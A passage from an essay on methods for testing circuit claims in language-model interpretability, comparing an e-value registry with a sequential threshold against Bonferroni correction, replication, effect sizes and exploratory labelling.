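After the tenth claim, another group tests claim 6 on 400 more prompts. The circuit wins 70 and loses 36, which multiplies its e-value by 113 and brings it to about 4,300. With four discoveries on record, the claim needs an e-value of at least 400, so it passes.

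The registry now has five discoveries. A Bonferroni correction for 200 claims would have required an e-value of 2,000 for every claim and missed claims 3 and 9. Testing each claim alone at level 0.05, which requires an e-value of 20, would have accepted claim 10 as well. Because only ten of the 200 places are in use, the FDR is at most 0.5%, a twentieth of the 10% target.

Submitters could piggyback, using a run of easy discoveries to lower the threshold for a doubtful claim, but this is hard to do. After 20 certain successes, a doubtful claim would still need an e-value of 95. The host of a benchmark or repository should nevertheless refuse claims that split one circuit into many.

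### Many prompts but few models

The registry tests each claim with about 2,000 model runs: 400 of the full model, plus 400 of each of two circuits under each of two kinds of ablation. This is little work compared with finding the circuit. For tasks with templates, the host can therefore give every claim its own prompts and avoid most of the problems that dependence causes.

Researchers have far fewer models to test than prompts to test them with. A registry could collect a hundred true discoveries about GPT-2 Small and still provide no evidence about how other language models work.

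To test a general claim, researchers have to sample trained networks as well as prompts. Suppose the null hypothesis is that at most half of all training runs produce a given mechanism. The most aggressive fair bet doubles the stake for each run that has the mechanism and loses everything at the first run without it. If all ten training runs that He and colleagues compared had shared a mechanism, the e-value would have been 1,024, about half the registry's threshold for a first discovery, and an eleventh run with the mechanism would have been enough to reach it. Few groups could afford to train a model with billions of parameters even twice.

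### Replication

Researchers could also skip the error budget and repeat every positive result, which wouldn't require them to count failures or agree on the order of the tests. In the earlier example of a thousand claims, 80 true and 45 false ones pass the first test. If someone tests all 125 again on fresh prompts, with the same power and significance level, about 64 true claims and two false ones remain, so about 3% of the confirmed claims are false.

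A second group that independently replicates a result can also catch problems that no significance level can guard against, such as a programming error or a circuit that fails on templates the group wrote itself. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a project that publishes open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work.

But the 3% depends on how many of the claims are true. If only ten of the thousand are true, about six true and two or three false claims pass both tests, and 28% of the confirmed claims are false. Requiring two successes at level 0.05 is equivalent to one test at a fixed level of 0.0025, which doesn't tighten when true claims are rare, as they may well be in an automated search. The registry's threshold loosens only as discoveries accumulate, so it stays strict if there are few. But for a few dozen carefully chosen circuits a year, replication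 by a group with different code would probably remove more errors than any online procedure.

### Effect sizes

A discovery in the registry may be unimportant, because with enough prompts and smaller bets, a circuit that beats its rival by one percentage point would also pass. Many readers would rather know how often the circuit and its rival each reproduce the model's answer, and how uncertain both figures are. Among the ten invented claims, claim 1 beats its rival by 15 percentage points and claim 6 by about eight. Those margins are more useful to someone choosing a circuit than the fact that both claims passed.

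Effect sizes alone do not solve the selection problem. Claims that pass a strict test often do so partly because the prompts happened to favor them, so their published scores tend to be too high, and the best score among thousands of candidates can be far too high. The host can correct this with little extra work by drawing another 400 prompts after a claim passes and publishing the score from only those prompts.

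An effect size also depends on the measure, as MAttr's conflicting results on CPR and CMD show.

### Labelling work as exploratory

A more basic objection is that circuit research is too young for formal testing. Researchers disagree about what a circuit must do to count as an explanation, and a registry would force them to settle on one null hypothesis too early. Researchers might also mistake a passed test for a good explanation. Lan and colleagues think a new field benefits from starting out free and flexible, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. On this view, researchers should label most circuit studies as exploratory and report them without p-values.

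This is good advice for the search itself, and the registry would not interfere with it. *The Generic Holdout* describes a similar arrangement, in which scientists generate hypotheses on one part of the data in any way they like and confirm them on another part before publication. Lan and colleagues themselves believe the field now has enough experience to begin setting standards. A host could also register several null hypotheses for the same circuit, each as a separate claim, and let readers decide which matter.

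Labels are less effective once other researchers build on a result. People adopted the IOI circuit as a reference despite the limits that Wang and colleagues had reported, and a label on the original paper might not have appeared in the papers that cited it. The dependency tracking that Lan and colleagues propose would show which exploratory circuits many later claims rely on, so the registry could test those first.
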